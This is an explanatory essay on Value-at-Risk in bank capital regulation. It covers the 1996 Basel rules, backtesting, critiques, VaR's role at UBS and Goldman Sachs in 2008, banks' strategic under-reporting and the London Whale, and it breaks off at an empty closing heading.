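In 1988 the Basel Committee, then a group of bank supervisors from twelve countries, agreed on minimum capital standards for loans. By the early 1990s banks were trading much more, and the Committee wanted them to hold capital against trading losses as well. It first tried to agree on a formula with securities regulators, but the attempt failed after the SEC calculated that the formula Europe preferred might cut the capital of American securities firms by 70% or more. In April 1993 the Committee proposed a similar formula for banks alone, with fixed percentages for each type of asset.

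Banks objected that the formula gave them too little credit for diversification and no reason to improve their risk management. They already had models they considered far more accurate, and they did not want to pay to measure the same risk twice. The Committee took the point about incentives seriously. In the second half of 1994, it asked fifteen banks to calculate the ten-day 99% VaR of the same test portfolio of about 350 positions. The raw answers differed widely, partly because some banks had misread the portfolio and partly because the banks treated options differently. *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) reported that slightly more than half of the answers were reasonably close together after the Committee allowed for these two problems.

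That was a modest result, but the Committee found it reassuring enough to let banks use their own models under certain conditions. It adopted the Market Risk Amendment in January 1996, and the rules took full effect at the start of 1998. Each day, a bank using its own model had to calculate a 99% VaR over a ten-day horizon, using at least a year of past prices. It also needed stress tests, independent reviews of the model and a risk unit separate from the traders, and it had to use the model in its own management. Hendricks and Hirtle thought this last condition would align the interests of managers and supervisors more closely, because managers who relied on the figure would want it to be right.

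The Committee chose some of these conditions to make banks' figures comparable. Hendricks and Hirtle explain that it required a year of data mainly to stop banks with similar risks from having very different capital requirements. The Committee had no evidence that a longer period made VaR more accurate. Banks needed a common standard. Five large American banks published VaR figures for 1996 at four different probability levels. J.P. Morgan reported $21 million at 95%, and Bankers Trust reported $39 million at 99%. If its gains and losses followed a bell curve, J.P. Morgan's figure would have been about $30 million at 99%.

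Supervisors hoped that investors would benefit as well. From 1997 the SEC required large companies to disclose their market risk in numbers, and VaR was one of the methods it accepted. But in *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk* (2003), Hirtle found that the capital figures banks disclosed under the new rules added little to what investors knew about differences between banks. The figures were more useful for following changes in one bank's risk over time. Danielsson's risk manager uses VaR in the same way, as a sign that something has changed.

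The rules let banks use their own models but gave them less capital relief than one might expect. Hendricks and Hirtle estimated that the main new charge would raise required capital by 1.5% to 7.5% at the banks they examined. Offsetting changes elsewhere in the rules might still lower some banks' total requirement.

### Capital and the backtest

Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital for general market risk had to be at least

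*3 × its average ten-day 99% VaR over the past 60 trading days*

or the previous day's VaR, if that was higher. To get a ten-day figure, a bank could multiply its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, or 3.16. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $50 million would have a ten-day VaR of $158 million and need $474 million of capital.

Supervisors then checked the model by backtesting. Every quarter the bank counted the exceptions to its one-day VaR over the past 250 trading days. A correct 99% model should have 2.5 on average, but the number varies by chance. If exceptions are independent, the probability of having exactly *k* of them is

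*C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ*

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions, and 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4% for one to four. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model will have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years.

Now suppose that the model is wrong and losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions are then 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%. A supervisor who questions only models with five or more exceptions will therefore miss this one in about 44% of years. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer wrong models but question more accurate ones, as the figures in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) show.

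| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that a correct model has at least this many | Chance that a model with a true rate of 2% has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | Below 0.1% | 97.0% |

More data would help. With two years of results and a threshold of eight exceptions, a supervisor would wrongly question a correct model about 13% of the time and miss the bad one about 22% of the time. But building a full record on a new model would take twice as long. The Committee wanted regular checks and settled for twelve months.

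Because no single cutoff worked well, the Committee created three zones. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and faces no consequences. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and its multiplier normally rises unless it can show that its model is sound, for example by showing that all the exceptions came from one sudden market shift. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone. Its multiplier goes to 4 almost automatically, and it must start improving its model.

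Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the bank's reported 99% VaR is really a 98% VaR. On a bell curve, the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, so raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4 roughly restores the capital that the bank would have held with a correct model.

Letting banks defend themselves was sensible, because many banks in the yellow zone would have had good models. If 90 of 100 banks had correct models and ten had models with a true exception rate of 2%, about ten of the correct models and six of the bad ones would have five or more exceptions in a typical year. The Committee knew the test was weak, but thought a clear and imperfect rule was "preferable to a purely judgmental standard" or to one with no incentives at all.

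### Where did the factor of 3 come from?

Banks complained more about the multiplier than about any other part of the rules, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. In its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), the Basel Committee replied that the models left out several risks. Large losses happen more often than a bell curve predicts, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and a model based on end-of-day positions misses trading during the day.

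Hendricks and Hirtle add that even a perfect ten-day 99% VaR would be too little capital. Four years of trading contain about 100 ten-day periods, so a bank holding only that much could expect to lose all of it roughly every four years. Supervisors could have asked for a 99.999% VaR instead, but such losses are too rare for anyone to have checked the estimate, so they preferred to multiply a number they could test. Comparisons with banks' actual trading results suggested that multiplying by 3 was enough, and stress test results also influenced the choice.

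None of this is a reason to choose 3 rather than 2.5 or 4. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) notes that people regarded the figure as a "somewhat arbitrary political compromise" until Gerhard Stahl offered a mathematical justification in 1997. Stahl used Chebyshev's inequality, by which any quantity with a finite variance has at most a 1/*k*² chance of being *k* or more standard deviations from its average. If gains and losses are symmetrical, the chance of a loss that large is at most 1/(2*k*²). Setting this equal to 1% gives *k* = 7.07, so the true 99% VaR can't be more than 7.07 standard deviations. A bell curve puts it at 2.33, so the true VaR is at most 7.07/2.33 = 3.03 times the bell-curve figure.

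So a factor of 3 is roughly enough for a bank that has the right standard deviation for its losses but knows nothing else about their distribution. Danielsson and colleagues reply that researchers know something about the distribution, and that a margin for complete ignorance is too expensive. Stahl's calculation came after the Committee had chosen the factor, and it doesn't cover errors in the standard deviation itself.

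Danielsson and colleagues also argued that the rules might encourage banks to underestimate VaR as much as possible, and the table supports this. If a bank whose results follow a bell curve reports its 98% VaR as the 99% figure, its reported VaR falls by 12%, while its average multiplier rises only from about 3.05 to 3.32. It therefore holds about 4% less capital than an honest bank. A bank that reported half its true VaR would hold even less. Even with the maximum multiplier of 4, its capital would be a third lower than that of an honest bank with a multiplier of 3. The obstacle was the supervisor's power to reject the model. Danielsson and colleagues wanted a lower fixed multiplier and larger increases for bad results, so that banks would gain more from a good model.

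The Federal Reserve considered a "precommitment" approach that would have relied much less on the models. A bank would choose how much capital to set aside for trading losses over a period and pay a penalty if it lost more. The supervisor would not need to decide whose VaR was right. But a bank close to failure has little reason to fear a penalty.

### The warnings of the 1990s

In *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), the options trader Nassim Taleb called on banks to suspend VaR as "potentially dangerous malpractice". He was replying to Philippe Jorion, an economist who had written a textbook on it. Taleb objected that nobody knew enough about rare events to give them a probability. He had seen portfolios move by seven or more standard deviations in quiet markets, which should practically never happen if returns followed a bell curve. He also predicted that bankers would take risks they did not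 understand and, after a disaster, show shareholders and taxpayers a VaR report as proof that they had been careful.

According to Taleb, he and Jorion agreed on many of the core points. But Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods. Defenders of VaR said that it would have prevented the Orange County losses. Taleb answered that the losses came from too much borrowing, which a clerk could have found with simple arithmetic. He was unimpressed that so many banks used VaR, because managers who want to avoid blame feel comfortable making the same mistakes as their competitors. The banks that kept the Gaussian copula because everyone else used it are evidence for his view.

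Taleb wanted risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each one, without probabilities. This would have met the need for a limit, and the options clearinghouse in Chicago already set collateral in much the same way. But someone would have had to choose the scenarios, and a bank has an interest in choosing mild ones. The Basel Committee required stress tests as well as VaR, but it based capital requirements on VaR.

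*Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), by Philippe Artzner and three co-authors, identified a different fault in VaR, which remains even if every probability is correct. The paper set out properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, including that the risk of two portfolios combined should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. VaR can break this rule. Suppose that a bank can lend $100 million to one company or $50 million to each of two, and that each company has an independent 0.7% chance of failing and repaying nothing. If the bank lends to one company, the chance of a loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero whatever the loan's size. If it lends to both, the chance that at least one fails is 1.4%, so the VaR is $50 million. A trader with a VaR limit would therefore lend all the money to one company.

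Expected shortfall correctly shows that the two smaller loans are less risky. In the worst 1% of cases, the single loan loses $70 million on average, while the two smaller loans together lose about $50 million. VaR rewards diversification when results follow a bell curve, as those of J.P. Morgan's desks were assumed to. It goes wrong when losses are rare and large, which is typical of loans and of traders who sell insurance against disasters.

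Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund founded in 1994, showed how these problems could spread. It lost more than $4 billion in 1998, mostly after Russia defaulted in August, and fourteen banks and securities firms took it over to prevent a disorderly collapse. Rahl, an investment manager who wrote a dissenting chapter on VaR, says VaR was integral to LTCM's strategy of seeking high returns with low variance.

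Others saw a danger in many firms using VaR at once. Bob Litzenberger of Goldman Sachs pointed out that when markets become more volatile, every firm's VaR rises. One firm can reasonably respond by selling, but if they all sell the same things, prices fall further. Holton replied that in most markets some traders are betting on a rise and others on a fall, so forced trades on the two sides should tend to cancel out. His argument is weaker when most of the traders with VaR limits are on the same side, and other firms had copied many of LTCM's trades.

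Jorion examined whether the new capital charges had destabilised markets in 1998. He argued that capital requirements should be fairly smooth over time, and that researchers had overlooked this because they were too focused on accurate one-day forecasts. The 1996 formula already smoothed requirements somewhat by averaging VaR over 60 days. If a bank's VaR doubles overnight and stays there, the average rises by only a sixth in the first ten trading days. But a trader already at an internal VaR limit would have to respond to the same doubling by immediately halving the position or getting the limit raised.

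## What part did Value-at-Risk play in the crisis of 2008?

The turmoil of 1998 gave researchers a first good test of banks' own VaR figures. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used the daily trading results and one-day 99% VaRs of six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. If the models had been correct, losses would have exceeded VaR on about 36 of the banks' combined 3,640 trading days. They did so on only 16 days, 14 of which fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and LTCM nearly collapsed. The other two were among the remaining 3,255 trading days.

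Losses rarely exceeded VaR, but some exceeded it by a large amount. At one bank, three losses exceeded VaR by an average of 5.8 times the standard deviation of its daily results. If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss at least one standard deviation beyond the 99% VaR would happen on only 0.04% of days.

Canada's six largest banks had even fewer exceptions. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found two in 7,354 trading days, when 74 were expected.

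Some of this caution came from accounting. Banks counted fees as trading profit but left them out of VaR, so their reported losses were smaller than the losses VaR was meant to cover. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%, although the rates of the three most cautious banks hardly changed. Regulators required banks that combined the VaRs of separate groups of positions to add them up, as if every group would lose money together, and some of those three banks did this. The backtest penalised banks for having too many exceptions but never for too few. The three most cautious banks also generally had the least experience and the simplest models, so they may have been allowing for their own mistakes.

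A VaR that is too high makes a model harder to judge because it produces fewer exceptions, which were the main evidence supervisors had. If a bank goes years without an exception, its model may be prudent or may fail when markets change, and backtesting can't show which.

### Too high, then too low

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which it dates from June 2007. Before the crisis, most of the banks had almost no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR), and their average VaR was roughly twice as high as it should have been. During the crisis, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two had them on 5% and 10% of days. In a year of 250 trading days, 4% is ten exceptions and 10% is 25. The exceptions also came in clusters.

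At the three banks with the most accurate VaR, the average VaR during the crisis was 40% to 70% of the loss that they exceeded on one day in 100. At the other two it was at most 30%, so a bank that reported a VaR of $50 million should have reported at least $167 million.

Over the whole period, though, four of the five banks had an exception rate statistically indistinguishable from 1%. A bank with no exceptions in 1,500 calm days and 20 in the next 500 has a rate of exactly 1%, but its model overstated risk during the calm days and understated it afterwards, when more was at stake.

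The change was especially sudden at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. According to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, UBS had 16 exceptions to its 99% VaR in the third quarter of 2007, or about one trading day in four. These were its first exceptions since 1998, although a correct model would have produced more than 20 over the intervening years. Credit Suisse had seven in the same quarter.

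In early 2008 UBS removed its American mortgage positions from its daily VaR. In its first-quarter report, quoted in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said that VaR was "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable way to control them. This judgement was reasonable, but it left the bank's most dangerous holdings out of its VaR. By the middle of 2008, UBS had written down about $42.8 billion on securities tied mostly to American mortgages, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The bank's *Annual Report 2008* records a loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs for the year.

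Switching to another standard method would probably not have closed gaps this large. Danielsson's VaRs for IBM shares all lay within about 30% of the middle of their range. In *The myth of the riskometer* (2009), he described this as the best anyone could do, because most assets are harder to model than IBM shares. But the VaRs of O'Brien and Szerszen's three better banks were too low by 30% to 60%, and those of the other two by at least 70%. Common methods all estimate risk from past prices, so they can all be wrong in the same direction, and by much more than they differ from each other.

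The banks' VaRs still contained some information about their risk. Before the crisis, a higher VaR tended to precede larger gains or losses the next day at all four banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's main sample. This remained true during the crisis at the three better banks, even though their VaRs were far too low. These results suggest that Danielsson's 2008 claim that a single VaR for a large bank was "essentially just random" is too strong.

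### Learning from calm years

The five American banks estimated VaR from one to five years of past prices, about three on average. UBS used five years. In its April 2008 report to shareholders, summarised in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, UBS acknowledged that these had been years of "relatively positive growth".

Suppose a bank's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, which gives a 99% VaR of $23 million. If the standard deviation then jumps to $30 million and stays there, the correct VaR rises to $70 million. A bank that finds its VaR by looking up the worst days in its sample will reach that figure slowly.

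| Trading days since the jump | Approximate VaR with one year of data | Approximate VaR with three years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $23 million | $23 million |
| 20 | $35 million | $26 million |
| 60 | $52 million | $35 million |
| 250 | $70 million | $56 million |

At first, losses exceed VaR on about 22% of days, which is close to the rate at UBS in the third quarter of 2007. After 60 days, the bank with three years of data still has only half the VaR it needs, and losses exceed it on about 12% of days. The bank with one year of data catches up faster, but the crisis will drop out of its data a year after it ends.

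Banks' actual VaRs also rose slowly. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the average VaR of their five banks increased only gradually until late 2008. Campbell surveyed major banks around the world in *The risk of value-at-risk* and found that VaR rose most sharply in the last quarter of that year, more than a year after the crisis began.

Other methods adjusted faster to changes in volatility. Berkowitz and O'Brien applied a GARCH model, which estimates tomorrow's volatility largely from the size of recent gains and losses, to each bank's total trading results. Between August and October 1998, its VaRs were 80% to 250% higher than in the previous three months at four of the five banks that had exceptions. The banks' own VaRs ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher. The GARCH model started from lower VaRs and had 20 exceptions in those months to the banks' 14, but its overall exception rate was about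 1%, the intended rate. In the later crisis, O'Brien and Szerszen found that this type of model still had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' models and its exceptions did not cluster.

The GARCH model, however, used only the bank's total profit or loss, so it couldn't show which desk or market the risk came from. A bank could not have used it to set limits for individual traders. The less accurate models stayed in use partly because they could do these things, much as the Gaussian copula stayed in use for practical reasons.

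Banks also had stress tests, which are meant to cover events missing from recent data. UBS's executives relied on stress tests more than on any other risk measure. But the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had based the scenarios on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The stress tests therefore depended too heavily on past data, as Value-at-Risk did.

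### Losses beyond the line

Even a VaR based on perfect data doesn't show how large the losses beyond it could be. In *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), Danielsson adds that losses exceed VaR so often that these events have very little to do with whether a bank goes bankrupt. The rules required multiplying VaR by three or more, but this covers larger losses only if the worst losses are a fairly stable multiple of ordinary bad ones.

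Expected shortfall is the obvious alternative to VaR. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from the banks' past results using a GARCH model with an added method for extreme losses. Before the crisis, their estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on days with exceptions, but during the crisis they were too low. Expected shortfall measures something more useful than VaR does, but it can't make up for a lack of data on extreme losses, and it needs a larger sample to be equally accurate.

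### Securities that looked almost riskless

The highest tranches of CDOs, known as "super senior", were UBS's largest single source of losses. Suppose a CDO contains $1 billion of mortgage securities, and the lower tranches absorb the first $200 million of losses. If the pool loses $150 million, an investor with the top $800 million loses nothing. If it loses $400 million, the investor loses $200 million, or a quarter of the investment. Data from several years of small losses in the pool would not show this risk.

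The super senior tranches of CDOs had the highest credit rating, AAA, and paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. UBS created CDOs, sold the other tranches and kept the super senior ones. By the start of the crisis, it held about $50 billion of them.

UBS relied too heavily on the AAA rating when it measured the risk of CDO tranches. An AAA-rated tranche does not behave like an AAA-rated company's bond, because in a downturn losses can quickly wipe out the tranches below it. Danielsson adds that the extra interest investors demand on top-rated companies' bonds tends to fall in a crisis, as they look for safety, while on CDOs it rose. A risk manager who treated the two alike would have expected CDOs to hold their value in the crisis, but they fell.

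The ratings also depended on weak information. Danielsson cites one security that Moody's rated, which was backed by 2,393 mortgages worth $413 million. The agency had data about each loan but did not check it against the borrower's application, and it gave one analyst a day to process the credit data. Moody's first estimated that a CDO that included this security would lose about 2%, then raised the estimate to 27%. The data used to rate such products often did not go back as far as a recession, when many borrowers default together.

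UBS bought protection on some of its super senior tranches. Because it considered these positions fully hedged, or "VaR neutral", they did not appear in its key internal risk reports, and they required very little capital. But one common type of hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Even if UBS had bought 4% protection on all $50 billion, the protection would have covered only $2 billion. The bank wrote down $21.7 billion on these tranches.

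A limit on face value would have caught a $50 billion position however safe it looked. J.P. Morgan had given up such limits in favour of VaR, and UBS had none in most of its business lines. VaR measured ordinary trading risk better, but limits on face value didn't depend on anyone judging a security's risk correctly.

### When everyone sells at once

Each of the problems so far could have hurt a single bank with a bad model. Danielsson's main argument in *The Emperor has no Clothes* is closer to Litzenberger's concern that many banks with VaR limits may sell at once. A forecast of financial risk, unlike a weather forecast, affects what it predicts, because it changes how people trade and their trades move prices. Danielsson concludes that a risk model "breaks down when used for regulatory purposes".

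Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same asset, and each has a VaR limit of $25 million. The asset's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its price changes) is 1%, so each bank's VaR is 2.33% of its holding, or $23 million. Then bad news raises volatility to 1.5%. Each bank's VaR rises to $35 million, and it must sell $285 million of the asset to get back under the limit. If every $1 billion of sales adds 0.1 percentage points to volatility, the ten banks' sales of $2.85 billion raise it to 1.78%, which puts every bank over its limit again.

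| Stage | Daily volatility | Each bank's VaR before it sells | Each bank's holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.00% | $23 million | $1,000 million |
| After the news | 1.50% | $35 million | $715 million |
| After the first sales | 1.78% | $30 million | $601 million |
| After the second sales | 1.90% | $27 million | $565 million |
| When the selling stops | 1.95% | $25 million | $550 million |

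Every bank ends up within its limit, but almost half of the rise in volatility comes from the banks' own selling. If only one bank had a VaR limit, volatility would end at 1.53%, and that bank would have to sell about $300 million rather than $450 million. Each bank in the example measured volatility correctly, but its VaR left out what the other banks would do.

Danielsson thinks this happened in 1998. After the Russian default, volatility more than doubled for some assets, many institutions broke their risk limits, and they all tried to move into safer assets. He compares it with the crash of 1987, when investors using a strategy called portfolio insurance all tried to sell futures at once, though regulation played no direct part then. In an earlier version of the paper (2000), Danielsson was more cautious about blaming VaR rules, because banks used their own models and so did not all follow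 the same trading strategy. He wrote that it was "yet unknown" whether regulation made them act more alike.

The evidence from banks doesn't show a rapid spiral of this kind. In the autumn of 1998, the VaRs in Berkowitz and O'Brien's sample followed no common pattern and had not risen much, so limits on them would have forced few sales. In the later crisis, VaRs at different banks did rise together, but over months. O'Brien and Szerszen therefore doubt that banks' VaRs could have produced the strong feedback the theory predicts. These studies cover only large commercial banks, though, and hedge funds or securities firms whose models reacted faster may have behaved differently.

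A slow VaR gives a late warning, but it has the advantage of spreading any forced selling over a longer time. A regulator who made every bank adopt a faster and more accurate model might improve each bank's forecasts but also make the next crash worse.

Slow models offer less protection against the reverse process, in which falling volatility lets banks hold more. If volatility in the example fell to 0.5% and stayed there for several years, a VaR limit of $25 million would eventually allow each bank to hold more than $2.1 billion. Banks would then be largest, and have the most to sell, when the long calm period ended.

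### How much of the damage was VaR's fault?

*The myth of the riskometer* quotes a 2008 article in which Nassim Taleb and Pablo Triana wrote that VaR "was to blame for the crisis". Adair Turner, chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, treated it as one of several causes in the Turner Review, published in March 2009. He criticised VaR models for using short periods of data and underestimating extreme losses. He also argued that complicated mathematics had falsely reassured managers, who should have worried about simpler signs such as rapidly growing balance sheets. The other causes he named included high leverage (borrowing a great deal relative to capital) and dependence on short-term funding.

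UBS is a good case for weighing these causes because its regulator examined it in detail. The regulator concluded that no single factor explained the losses. The board wanted the investment bank to catch up with its rivals. UBS could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating, and it lent the money to its trading desks on the same favourable terms, whatever they did with it. Desks could therefore profit from super senior tranches that paid very little, if they held enough of them. UBS also had no hard limits on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007.

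UBS also had warnings from outside its risk models. Some competitors began to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's own research analysts published worrying material about subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But the analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to be affected. The bank also assumed that it could sell the asset-backed securities in its liquidity reserve within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and wrote down $1.99 billion on them.

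Confidence in UBS's risk controls, which relied heavily on VaR and stress tests, weakened the case for other safeguards, although VaR did not create the growth targets or the cheap funding. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the bank felt able to charge every desk the same for funding because people generally believed that these controls were sensitive enough. For a similar reason, the bank did not regard the size of its balance sheet as a useful measure of risk.

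UBS was also fairly strict about the risks it could see. Its management repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and rejected several deals to finance heavily indebted companies. Meanwhile it built up a huge position in securities that hardly registered in VaR. This is the error maximisation that the VoxEU article described, which can happen without anyone cheating. The commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took incalculable risks for bonuses. They thought the securities were safe and kept buying more in the second quarter of 2007.

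A limit on leverage would have been harder to get around. Danielsson's *The myth of the riskometer* quotes Philipp Hildebrand of the Swiss National Bank, who observed that the two large Swiss banks were among the world's best-capitalised large banks by risk-based measures and among the worst by simple leverage. If a bank must hold capital equal to 3% of all its assets, $50 billion of super senior tranches require $1.5 billion of capital, whatever their rating. But a bank with only this limit would need the same amount of capital for $50 billion of government bonds, so it would have a reason to replace them with something riskier. Each kind of limit covers a weakness in the other, but UBS had only the risk-based kind.

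VaR therefore contributed to UBS's losses, and its influence was greatest where the bank had no other check on risk. UBS could have lost far less, even with the same poor model, if it had set a face-value limit or a realistic price for funding. A better model would have shown the position in the bank's reports, but if the growth targets and cheap funding had stayed the same, someone would still have had to act on it.

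### The meeting at Goldman Sachs

Managers at Goldman Sachs did act, as Joe Nocera reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in January 2009. In December 2006 the firm's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but Goldman compared its results with its risk models every day, and its managers thought the pattern was worth discussing. About 15 people, including risk managers and senior traders, met to review the firm's positions, its VaR and its other risk measures, and to discuss how the mortgage market felt to traders. They decided to reduce the risk by selling some mortgage securities and hedging others, and Goldman avoided much of the loss its rivals suffered the following summer.

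Onstwedder had this use in mind when he defended risk figures as a way to get people talking about their positions. But the first sign of trouble was a run of ordinary losses, and ten small losses can occur without a single exception. If a desk is equally likely to make or lose money each day, the chance of ten losing days in a row is about one in 1,000. VaR helped show managers what normal results should look like, so they could see that something had changed without accurately estimating how much they might lose.

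UBS had a similar opportunity. In the first half of 2007, its hedge fund business, Dillon Read Capital Management, lost money on mortgage securities. The bank's internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could rapidly eat through the lower tranches of a CDO. The committee asked for a detailed study of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but UBS got the results only after the crisis had begun, whereas Goldman got its answer in time.

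One success is weak evidence that such meetings usually work. Goldman's executives gave their account after they had turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the times when a bank met after ten bad days and sold just before prices recovered. Goldman's models were not unusually good either. Danielsson reports that in August 2007 its chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" in markets where its quantitative funds traded. If price moves followed a bell curve, even one that large would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe.

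Goldman's decision also protected Goldman rather than the financial system. When a bank sells a risky security or buys a hedge, somebody else takes on the risk. Goldman could sell and hedge at tolerable prices in the winter of 2006–07 because other firms were still willing to take on that risk, and some banks, including UBS, were adding to their mortgage holdings. If all the large banks had made the same decision in the same week, they would have found few buyers.

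## What happened when Value-at-Risk limits became costly, and how were the rules changed?

People have little reason to falsify a risk figure that is only used to start a discussion. But the 1996 rules based a bank's capital requirement on its own VaR, so reporting a lower figure saved money immediately, while the penalty for too many exceptions came months later, if at all. Understating VaR is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital now and expects to have more later.

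Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks deliberately under-reported their risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations of the VaRs and exceptions reported by 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They compared each bank's equity (its shareholders' capital as a share of its assets) at the start of a quarter with the number of exceptions it had during that quarter.

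A bank that loses capital may start taking more or less risk, but this alone should not change its number of exceptions, because its VaR should rise or fall with the risk and losses should still exceed it on one day in 100. The method also compared each bank with its own average, so permanently poor modelling at some banks could not produce the result, and it removed the effect of shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

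When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, with some simplifying assumptions, that such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20%. The two figures are roughly consistent. If losses follow a bell curve, they exceed 80% of the true VaR on about 3.1% of days, or about twice in a quarter of 63 trading days, compared with 0.6 times for an accurate VaR.

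The saving was worthwhile but not enormous. In 2008 the VaR-based capital charge averaged 4.1% of the banks' tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, so cutting the charge by a fifth would have freed about 0.8% of that capital. At the bank with the largest charge, it would have freed 2.7%. The effect was stronger at banks with more trading risk relative to their equity, which had more to gain.

### Bad incentives or bad models?

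A bank might also have low equity and many exceptions because the crisis caught it unprepared. Its mortgage losses would reduce its capital, and its VaR model, being slow to adjust, would keep producing exceptions for months. Comparing banks within the same quarter doesn't remove this problem, because some were much worse prepared than others. Begley and colleagues think it unlikely that large, sophisticated banks kept being surprised, but the experience of UBS casts some doubt on that.

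Their better answer uses the zones of the backtest. A bank with up to three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if it has one more, so it has a reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight already expects extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier, so it loses less by understating its risk. The quality of a bank's model, however, should not change suddenly between three exceptions and four. Banks in the first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those in the second averaged 2.38. Among only the banks with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

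This is a large jump, but the second group contains only 24 observations. Most of them probably come from the crisis, since exceptions were rare in other years. A bank with five or six recent exceptions is also still more likely to have a bad model than a bank with two. Low equity had its effect mainly in quarters when the whole banking system was under stress. Capital was hardest to raise in those quarters, as the incentive explanation requires, but models were also least accurate then.

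When several banks share a loan to the same borrower, each makes its own estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates than other lenders in the same group. A surprise in the trading book can't explain that difference. The two studies make it likely that banks short of capital deliberately understated their risk, though the 20% figure is a rough estimate.

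Banks could do this without lying, because they could defend many different modelling choices. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely when a bank's equity was low, which suggests that the volatility estimate was one of the choices banks used. Banks had similar freedom over the figures they gave investors. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012) criticises some for moving from a 99% to a 95% confidence level during the crisis. If returns follow a bell curve, that change lowers VaR by 29% even when the bank's positions stay the same.

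### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the bank that popularized VaR, found a VaR limit inconvenient in 2012 even though it was not short of capital. It earned a record $21.3 billion that year, according to its *Form 8-K* (2013).

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's spare deposits, and its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. In a March 2013 report, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced the trouble to the end of 2011, when the bank told the CIO to reduce the capital its positions required. Selling the riskiest positions would have meant taking losses, so the traders added positions that were supposed to offset them. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion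 to $157 billion in three months.

In mid-January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank. They expected a new model to lower the CIO's VaR soon. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. If VaR moves in proportion to positions, the CIO would have had to cut its holdings by 28% to get back within its limit under the old model, but could increase them by 44% under the new one.

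Part of the improvement came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, found that one calculation divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility in that calculation and lowered the VaR. Staff also had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand.

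Investors could not have spotted the change. GlobalCapital reports that when the bank announced its first-quarter results in April, it gave the CIO's VaR as $67 million without mentioning the new model. The figure for the same quarter of 2011 was $60 million under both models, so the comparison with the year before looked normal. On 10 May, Dimon disclosed a $2 billion trading loss, which eventually grew to more than $6 billion. The same day, the bank went back to the old model and restated the $67 million as $129 million.

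### Who could object, and what did it achieve?

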